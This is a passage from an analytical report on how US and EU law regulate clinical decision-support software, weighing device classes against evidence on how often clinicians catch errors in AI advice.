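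Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, whether it narrowly misses one or misses all four. The FDA's examples of devices include a program that uses brain images to distinguish types of stroke and a program that offers doctors a ranked list of depression treatments. The second program fails only because it doesn't give doctors the full studies and enough detail about how the studies fit the patient. The two programs are very different in directness and urgency, but both are devices under the test. Any difference in the requirements that apply to them has to come from the three device classes.

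Enforcement discretion adds a middle category in law but not in practice, because a developer has about as few obligations when the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements as when the product is not a device. Obligations rise from almost none to those of a regulated device at the threshold where the FDA begins enforcement, so developers have a strong reason to stay below it. In the cardiovascular pair, one way to do so is to declare a longer prediction window.

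### Images, signals and patients

The input criterion can decide a product's status regardless of how directly its outputs become actions. In another of the FDA's paired examples, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings and recommends a specific diagnosis, which a professional must review and finalise. If the software works from the radiologist's written findings, the FDA does not regulate it. If it also analyses the image, the FDA regulates it as a device, even though a professional still reviews the same kind of draft.

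The criterion can apply even to software that gives tentative advice. One program in the guidance examines five successive intervals between heartbeats, notes a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. The agency classifies the program as a device, in part because the intervals count as a pattern. The agency also treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but a single laboratory blood glucose result as medical information.

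One defence of this rule is that doctors can check a conclusion drawn from a few written facts more easily than one drawn from thousands of pixels or heartbeats. If so, the type of input is a guide to the pass-through rate, but a very rough one, since a radiologist can look at the image that the software analysed, and nobody can easily check a risk score that combines ordinary test results in a complicated way. The FDA itself explains the rule mostly by pointing out that it has regulated products that analyse images and signals as devices for many years.

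Software that advises patients or their carers also remains a device, because the Cures Act exempts only recommendations to health professionals. A program that suggests a class of over-the-counter allergy drug can therefore be exempt when a doctor uses it and a device when a patient does, even though a person decides whether to take the advice in both cases. Under the 2019 draft, the FDA would not have enforced device requirements for patient software that informed decisions about non-serious conditions, if patients could understand the basis for its advice. The later versions instead refer developers to the FDA's other policies. General chatbots now give patients this kind of advice too, whatever their declared purpose.

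One of those other policies, on wellness products, changed on the same day in January 2026 and also includes a directness test. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if, among other conditions, it makes no medical claims and its outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action. It may suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be advised to see a professional without being told why.

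### Evidence for a diagnosis without a doctor

The FDA asked for far more from IDx-DR, a product at the other end of the scale, which it authorised in April 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. It was the first device the agency authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it advises another screening in 12 months.

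*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the trial behind the decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where existing staff learned to use the camera. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images of the same patients' eyes, and an independent reading centre graded the images.

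Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, or 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 90%. The investigators had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

The software was thus wrong about 90 patients. It would have sent 65 healthy patients to a specialist, who would examine them before treating anything, and told 25 patients who needed a specialist to come back in a year. If specialists correct every false alarm, only the 25 missed cases lead to wrong actions, and the pass-through rate *p* is 25/90, or about 0.28. If a needless referral also counts as a wrong action, *p* is 1. Even for software that diagnoses without a doctor, *p* therefore depends on what counts as an action and on who sees the patient next.

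The FDA placed IDx-DR in class II, with special controls that include clinical performance data, human factors testing and user training. The maker of the long-range cardiovascular score doesn't have to submit any trial to the FDA. The agency recommends only that the software or its label describe the validation results, so that doctors can judge them.

IDx-DR would be a device even if it only gave an eye specialist a list of possibilities, because it analyses images. Directness did affect what the trial had to show, because with no clinician to interpret the result, the software's own decisions had to be accurate enough.

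### Reactions and later action

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January 2026 changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger agreed that the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, and they welcomed simpler disclosure rules. But they found it unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment. They questioned whether it had put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

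In 2022 the FDA recommended that makers summarise the logic or methods of their software. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user, and warns against information overload. A short explanation may well be more useful than a long one that no doctor reads. But the agency now allows software to give a single answer in more cases because a doctor reviews it, while asking makers to give the doctor less information for that review. The guidance cites one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper, and no measurements of how often doctors catch wrong recommendations.

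The agency has since turned to regulating generative AI. In August 2026, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers doubted the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

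Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has called for Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

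## How the European Union classifies medical software

In the European Union, software that suggests chemotherapy to an oncologist is a medical device, even if the oncologist can review the basis for its advice. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, has to examine the software before it goes on sale. In the United States, the same software can fall outside device law if the oncologist can review the basis for its advice.

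The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, has four classes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes class I as low risk, class IIa as low to medium, class IIb as medium to high and class III as high. Unlike N12's categories, these classes are tiers because they carry obligations. Makers of class I software certify it themselves. From class IIa upwards, a notified body checks the documentation, and it checks more of it in the higher classes. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation too.

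### Rule 11 and the international grid

Rule 11 of the regulation determines the class of most standalone medical software. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decisions could lead to surgery or seriously damage someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

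The rule keeps severity as a criterion but almost drops directness. Any information that somebody uses in a decision counts, whether it is one item among many or the only basis for treatment. In the insulin example, the reference value and the unsigned order both inform a decision about a dose, and a wrong dose can kill, so on a literal reading both are in class III. The pump controller is in class III under a different rule. Rule 11 does not apply to software that only controls hardware, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, but Rule 22 puts closed-loop systems, which measure a patient and adjust the treatment themselves, in the highest class. The three products are therefore in the same class, even though the number of people between the figure and the injection is very different for each.

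The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission, softened this result in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The guidance, known as MDCG 2019-11 and revised in June 2025, is not binding, but it contains a table that maps N12's grid onto the EU classes.

| Situation | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
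|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

N12's category IV becomes class III, category III becomes IIb, and categories I and II both become IIa. The table makes the class depend partly on directness again, since software for a critical situation drops two classes if it only informs. But six of the nine cells are in class IIa and none is in class I. The guidance can also be far more lenient than the rule it interprets. The table puts the insulin calculator, which is in N12's category II, in class IIa, while a literal reading of the rule puts it in class III.

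Manufacturers complain that the rule puts too much software in too high a class. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the rule's broad wording has often put products in class IIa or IIb, and that the Commission's own evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification" in some cases. The vast majority of medical software now on the market is in class IIa or above, according to a speaker quoted by RAPS. The evaluation's wider findings about device law include unnecessary costs and delays before patients get new devices, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

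The complaint is most convincing for the bottom row of the table. A program that predicts migraines for a doctor can do little harm even if the doctor accepts every prediction, yet it must be reviewed by a notified body, like a program that treats a non-serious condition. For critical conditions, how convincing the complaint is depends on how many errors clinicians catch.

### The proposed new rule

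On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 and put the terms "inform" and "drive" into the law itself. The new text, in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment or prediction. It puts this software in "class I, unless the output is intended for a disease or condition" that meets one of the following descriptions.

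| Class | Wording of the exception |
|---|---|
| III | "in a critical situation with a risk of causing death" or irreversible deterioration |
| IIb | "in a serious situation with a risk of causing a serious deterioration" or surgery |
| IIb | "to drive clinical management in a critical situation" |
| IIa | "in a non-serious situation" |
| IIa | "to drive clinical management in a serious situation" |
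| IIa | "to inform clinical management in a critical or serious situation" |

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this. deGRANDSON, a consultancy, wrote that the vast majority of standalone medical software would fall into class I. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, concludes that class I would be impossible to reach.

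COCIR is right about the wording as it stands, which leaves no software for a disease or condition in class I. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious. The exceptions put all software for non-serious situations in class IIa, whatever the software does. In serious and critical situations, even software that only informs is in class IIa. A manufacturer cannot choose a lower class, because a separate provision of the regulation requires the highest applicable one.

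The Commission may well have meant a more generous reading, in which the exceptions that name only a situation refer to software that treats or diagnoses. If non-serious software were always in class IIa, the opening words about class I would have no effect, and lawyers tend to avoid readings that make words pointless. RAPS also reported that a Commission official said the aim was to avoid up-classification. Under this reading, the proposal matches the current guidance in seven of the nine cells. The other two, driving and informing care in a non-serious situation, drop from class IIa to class I.

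Class I would therefore cover either two cells of the grid or none. deGRANDSON's prediction holds only if the generous reading is correct and most medical software is for minor conditions. As drafted, the proposal leaves the software at IIa or above. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding "to treat or diagnose" to the three exceptions that lack it.

The literal reading also causes a problem with class III, the highest class. Software that only informs care in a critical situation could be placed there if there is a risk of death, and the later words about informing would then have little effect. COCIR points out that the draft doesn't specify whether the risk has to come from the output, the disease or the surrounding situation. If it can come from the disease, any software for a deadly disease might be put in class III, however indirect its role.

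COCIR's main objection is that the border between informing and driving care would decide which software is in class I, and that manufacturers, who write their own intended purpose, could describe a product as informing care to stay in the lower class. But on either reading of the draft, informing and driving lead to different classes only in critical situations, where informing is in class IIa and driving in IIb. The concern about wording does apply to the border between diagnosing and aiding diagnosis. On the generous reading, software for a minor condition is in class IIa if it diagnoses and in class I if it aids diagnosis, the same distinction that separated N12's two skin-lesion programs.

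Staying in class IIa would also become less burdensome. Notified bodies now audit manufacturers at least once a year. The European Commission would let them wait 24 months between audits if earlier audits and safety data raise no concerns.

### Replacing inform and drive with professional oversight

COCIR wants to drop both terms and base the class on whether a health professional oversees the output.

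| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| Professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

A stroke detector that doctors use on brain scans would be in class IIa. An app that lets patients or their families look for signs of stroke in smartphone pictures would be in class III. An insulin calculator would be in class IIb if patients use it alone and in IIa if a professional oversees it. This improves on N12, which deals with unsupported patients by treating their disease as more severe.

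Oversight is also a closer measure of how directly an output becomes an action than the words "inform" and "drive" are. COCIR argues that authorities can check for oversight by asking whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and can reject it. It adds that oversight should be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective".

That phrase is meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but the rest of the proposal still allows it. COCIR defines oversight as a professional's *ability* to review an output in time and to accept or reject it. A clinician who signs forty orders without opening any of them had that ability each time. The class would also depend on whether the manufacturer intends professionals to oversee the output. A manufacturer can write in its instructions that professionals oversee the output as easily as it can write that the software informs care,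 so COCIR's criterion has the same weakness that COCIR finds in the Commission's.

The definition also covers a doctor who does not approve individual doses. COCIR distinguishes a doctor "in the loop", who accepts or rejects every dose, from one "on the loop", who monitors the software over time, for example with a dashboard that shows whether its performance is drifting. If the software sends a patient 14 units instead of 8, the dashboard might reveal a pattern of errors a week later, but it will not stop that dose, so the pass-through rate for that dose is 1. This supervision can protect later patients, but it is retrospective, and COCIR's definition is supposed to exclude retrospective supervision.

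Manufacturers have a strong incentive to declare oversight, because in a critical situation it lowers the class from III to IIa and normally removes the need for a clinical investigation. Software with oversight is in the same class whether the situation is critical or serious, even though reviewers in a critical situation need to catch more of the errors and probably have less time. The criterion could work if manufacturers had to show in a study how many wrong outputs professionals stop, but COCIR does not propose this.

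COCIR also offers a simpler version that has no class III and puts software without oversight in class IIb for both critical and serious conditions. It argues that software usually does harm indirectly, through what someone does next. It adds that the EU's device database listed only three class III software products, all of which program implanted nerve stimulators and are in class III because of the implant. The count is weak evidence, because most manufacturers did not yet have to register their products there. The argument about indirect harm also fails for some products COCIR had placed in class III. For example, a person whose phone software wrongly classifies a melanoma as harmless may never show it to a doctor.

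The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) brings together national medical associations. Its *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) would instead keep the Commission's wording and add two sentences. One states that the medical professional "remains ultimately responsible for clinical decisions". The other exempts software updates, such as updates to decision support, from a new assessment by a notified body if they do not materially change the risk to patients.

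CPME justifies the lighter treatment of updates partly by citing the doctor's responsibility. But holding the doctor responsible for a mistake does not make anyone more likely to notice it. An update can raise a program's error rate without changing anything the doctor sees on the screen. The Commission's proposal would require notified bodies to distinguish, in their procedures and contracts, between changes that manufacturers need not report, changes they must report and changes that need approval first.

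### The link to the AI Act

A device's class also affects its obligations under the EU's AI Act. An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only the narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may avoid this classification. High-risk systems have to meet further requirements, including on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

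The border between class I and class IIa therefore determines both whether AI software needs a notified body and whether it counts as high-risk under the AI Act on that basis. At present, an AI program that predicts migraines needs a notified body and is therefore high-risk. On the generous reading of the new Rule 11, it would be exempt from both sets of obligations. COCIR's version would exempt even software that treats minor conditions with no professional involved, and the AI Act's requirement to design for human oversight would no longer apply to that software because of its device class.

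The Commission's device proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical software in class IIa and above. The Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, but the EU can add AI requirements through the product laws instead. The Commission wants to move medical devices from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules. Class IIa software would still need a notified body, but its class would no longer trigger the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal would allow but not require the Commission to write AI requirements for devices after the move.

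CPME opposes the move because safeguards such as human oversight would not apply. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supports it in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) but warns that some devices could remain high-risk by another route. The AI Act also lists sensitive uses, including triage of emergency patients, and a system on that list can be high-risk whatever its device class.

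Legislators considered the same move when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament voted for it on 26 March, according to Medical Device Network, but the final compromise left it out. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, reported in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) on 7 May that medical technology would stay under the high-risk rules. Machinery did move to Section B, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) expressed some frustration about this on behalf of device makers.

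The amendment preserved the link but delayed its effect. High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original Act set 2 August 2027. The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component". Functions that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically be high-risk, according to an analysis on Mondaq. This is a directness test of a kind, and it may help makers of AI features inside larger devices. It does not help makers of software that is itself the device, because the Act covers such software even if it is not a safety component.

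The device proposal could still remove the link before August 2028. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have to agree on a text, and until then the current Rule 11 applies. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, some of which are notified bodies with a commercial interest in the outcome.

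## Experiments on clinicians who review software advice

Both the American exemption for decision support and the European proposals to lower the class of reviewed software assume that professionals will catch many of the software's errors. The more errors they catch, the lower the pass-through rate, *p*, which is the share of wrong outputs that still become actions.

Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 5% of cases. If reviewers miss one error in ten, 0.5% of all cases end in a wrong action. If they miss eight in ten, 4% do, close to the 5% that would result if the program acted alone. With either set of reviewers, the manufacturer could declare that the program only informs clinical management.

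Investigators can estimate *p* by planting wrong advice among correct advice and counting how often clinicians give a wrong final answer. This gives an upper limit on *p*, because clinicians would have made some of the same mistakes without the software.

### Wrong ratings and missing prompts on mammograms

The problem is older than modern AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites experiments in which wrong prompts from earlier detection software made clinicians miss cancers they had found without the software.

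In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. It suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. So *p* was at most about 0.8 for the first group and 0.55 for the second.

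These figures may not apply in a real clinic. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

A newer experiment with the same kind of image and a similar rating scale found a lower rate. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system's recommendations. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before making up their minds.

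Software can also mislead clinicians by not flagging something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

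The same readers did better with the software than without it on cases where the AI raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21%. One possible reason is that readers can check the area a false prompt marks, but don't know where to look when a prompt is missing.

### Faulty advice from language models

Clinicians can also follow written advice from a language model when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI and its errors. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the investigators put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

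The physicians who received faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, and named the right diagnosis first 18 points less often. If the reasoning scores average all six cases, and the three sound recommendations did no harm, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that training is useless.

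An experiment on replies to patients comes closest to measuring *p* directly, since a draft that a doctor sends unchanged is the action. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises this 2025 study by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Ninety per cent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

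Doctors in real clinics seem to be choosier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Low use limits how many errors can reach patients, though a doctor who edits a draft for tone may still leave a wrong fact in it.

### The cost of rejecting correct advice

A reviewer who rejects everything has a pass-through rate of zero and makes the software useless. To judge a reviewer fairly, the calculation also needs *r*, the share of the software's correct outputs after which the clinician still does the wrong thing:

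share of cases that end wrong = *e* × *p* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

An experiment from August 2026 provides enough detail to fill in all three numbers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians written dermatology questions. The physicians answered each question, saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, and could then keep or change their first answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The reported counts for the 736 decisions imply this breakdown.

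| | Physician ended right | Physician ended wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Software wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

The software was wrong in 92 cases, so *e* was 12.5%. Physicians ended with a wrong answer in 61 of those, which makes *p* at most 0.66. In 44 of the 61, however, they had been wrong before they saw the advice. In the other 17, or 18% of the 92 cases, the advice led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

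The top row is more relevant to the case for human review. Physicians stopped 31 of the software's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where the software was right, mostly because they kept their own answer. Review therefore raised the share of wrong answers from 12.5%, the software's own error rate, to 17.4%. These were exam-style questions, and a doctor who can examine the patient may add information that the software lacks. But a regulator cannot assume that adding a reviewer always lowers the number of wrong actions, especially as models become more accurate than the people checking them.

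Other experiments show the same reluctance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the cases where it contradicted their own. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access to the model scored so far below the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that AI did help physicians in later trials, but that physicians working with the model still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

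In everyday practice, prescribing software warns of possible allergies and drug interactions so often that clinicians dismiss most of the warnings, many of them rightly. As a result, few false alarms change a prescription, but a clinician in the habit of dismissing alerts can also dismiss a correct and important one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, by five radiology societies, describes a related tendency called algorithmic aversion, in which users reject information that comes from an algorithm.

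### Trials in which reviewed AI improved care

The largest trials of AI whose output clinicians review had good results, which Sánchez describes in detail. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would show what the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

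A colonoscopy trial with 685 patients tested software that marked suspicious tissue on the video. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40% to 55%. The trial did not measure deaths from cancer.

These results are compatible with a high *p*. If clinicians alone are wrong in 10% of cases and the software in 5%, clinicians will do better with the software even if they miss 80% of its errors, provided that they accept its correct advice. A product can therefore be worth using even if its reviewers catch few of its errors, but its safety then comes mainly from its accuracy. The Swedish investigators tested their system in a randomised trial, the kind of evidence that developers can skip under lighter tiers.

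The form of the output may also help explain the difference. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on an image is easy to check, because the doctor can look at the spot, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. None of the trials tested this hypothesis, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

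### Experience and training

Experience lowers *p* in most of these experiments, but by widely varying amounts. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara written breast-imaging cases with an estimated cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77% when it was correct. More senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 89% and 91% of cases, respectively.

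*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar result for brain scans. The AI's false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the AI. But the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study gave a wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, so experience alone does not guarantee a low *p*.

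Practice with a faulty system may not help either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to decide whether to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whichever label they had. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, but they still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of those labelled barely sensitive. At those recovery rates, treating the second group less often would mean about five fewer recoveries among its 30 patients.

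The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, so it was reasonable to trust the label at first. But when they withheld the drug from a group, they had few chances to see it work in that group and learn that the label was wrong.

### Explanations and the order of advice

The review criterion in US law would be a good reason for lighter rules if explanations reliably helped clinicians spot errors. According to The Hospitalist, Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 states, about half of whom saw explanations with the AI's predictions. The clinicians had to decide whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

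Standard AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Explanations did not undo this loss, even though they showed clinicians that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

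The Milan experiment had a more encouraging result. When the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the image areas that had influenced the AI, the share of altered recommendations they followed fell from 36% to 18%. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the investigators altered the recommendations after the AI had made them. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, a heatmap could contradict the advice beside it, whereas when an AI really misreads an image, its heatmap comes from the same misreading. Practice may also explain part of the drop, since the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three phases, when they had more experience with the cases.

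Cited sources can make a model's error more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the model's citations supported its answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a citation supported the model, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no supporting citation. The citations were still useful overall, since the model was right more often when they supported it.

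Another common proposal is to ask clinicians to form their own view before seeing the software's advice. This made almost no difference in Milan, where radiologists who had already read the image changed to the altered recommendation in 34% of cases, compared with 36% when the recommendation came first. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, likewise found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

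### Time, workload and rare errors

The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from its exemption because it expects people to rely on automation more when they are rushed. That is plausible, but none of these experiments varied the time available or the number of cases waiting. The Milan investigators mention time pressure only as a possible explanation for some of their results. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Estimates of *p* from such settings may be too low for a busy ward, or too high because people might check more carefully when a real patient could be hurt.

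Most investigators plant errors in a quarter or more of cases to get enough data. Real software is wrong less often, and people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss more disease as disease becomes less common. If the same is true of software errors, *p* will rise as products improve. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, but reviewers who used to miss one error in ten now miss five in ten. Wrong actions would stay at 0.5% of cases, so patients would not benefit from the update.

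Clinicians may also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced detection software. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as an early warning because the study was not randomised and the mix of patients or the season might explain the change. If the effect is real, a value of *p* measured before launch would be too low a few months later.

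Legal incentives could push in the same direction. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for following wrong advice and also for rejecting correct advice. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) reported research suggesting that doctors who overrule AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit, which would give doctors who know of this risk a reason to approve the AI's advice.

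### Can a declared purpose predict the pass-through rate?

In every experiment in the table below, a professional made the final decision, and a manufacturer could have declared each product an aid to that decision. All the products would be non-autonomous on IMDRF's newer scale. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that ended in a wrong answer, so it is an upper limit on *p*. For Milan, it counts only wrong advice that radiologists followed.

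| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong answers without the wrong advice | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Senior residents | 9% (correct advice) | 11% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior residents | 23% (correct advice) | 55% |
| AuntMinnieEurope, on Milan | Breast radiologists | Not reported | 34–36% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 18% (correct advice) | 55% |
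| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% (correct advice) | 80% |
| Taib and colleagues | Screening readers | 29% (no advice) | 61% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology physicians | 48% (no advice) | 66% |
| PcMED Project, on draft replies | Primary care physicians | Not reported | 67% |

For software that is wrong 5% of the time, the range from 11% to 80% means that about 0.5% to 4% of cases end in error. Some of the spread comes from differences in method, and several of the samples are small. But the two groups of residents in Ankara differed by a factor of five with the same software and cases.

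A declared purpose contains some useful information. It can specify who will use the software, and a product for specialists may well have a lower *p* than the same product for trainees. It also describes the task, which gives a regulator some idea of how easily a user can check the output. But it contains little about workload, lost skill, the rarity of errors or the user's legal worries, all of which can change after the product goes on sale.

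None of the experiments compared the words "inform" and "drive" on otherwise identical software, so their effect on clinicians is unknown. The nearest evidence concerns whether advice is labeled as coming from an AI or a human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports that physicians adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate under both. If clinicians respond so similarly to the two labels, instructions that call the output "for reference only" seem unlikely to make them check it more carefully. A manufacturer could test this by giving its intended users the software with a few planted errors, but neither the US exemption nor the European classes depend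 on the result of such a test.

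## When advisory software decided in practice

Hospitals and insurers have used advisory software on far more people than any of these experiments included, but have seldom measured how many of its errors their reviewers catch. Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who tested a product after their own hospital adopted it, and from journalists and lawyers who obtained insurers' internal records.

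### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that predicts it. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. A nurse or doctor still has to examine the patient and order tests or antibiotics, so the model at most drives care on the N12 scale.

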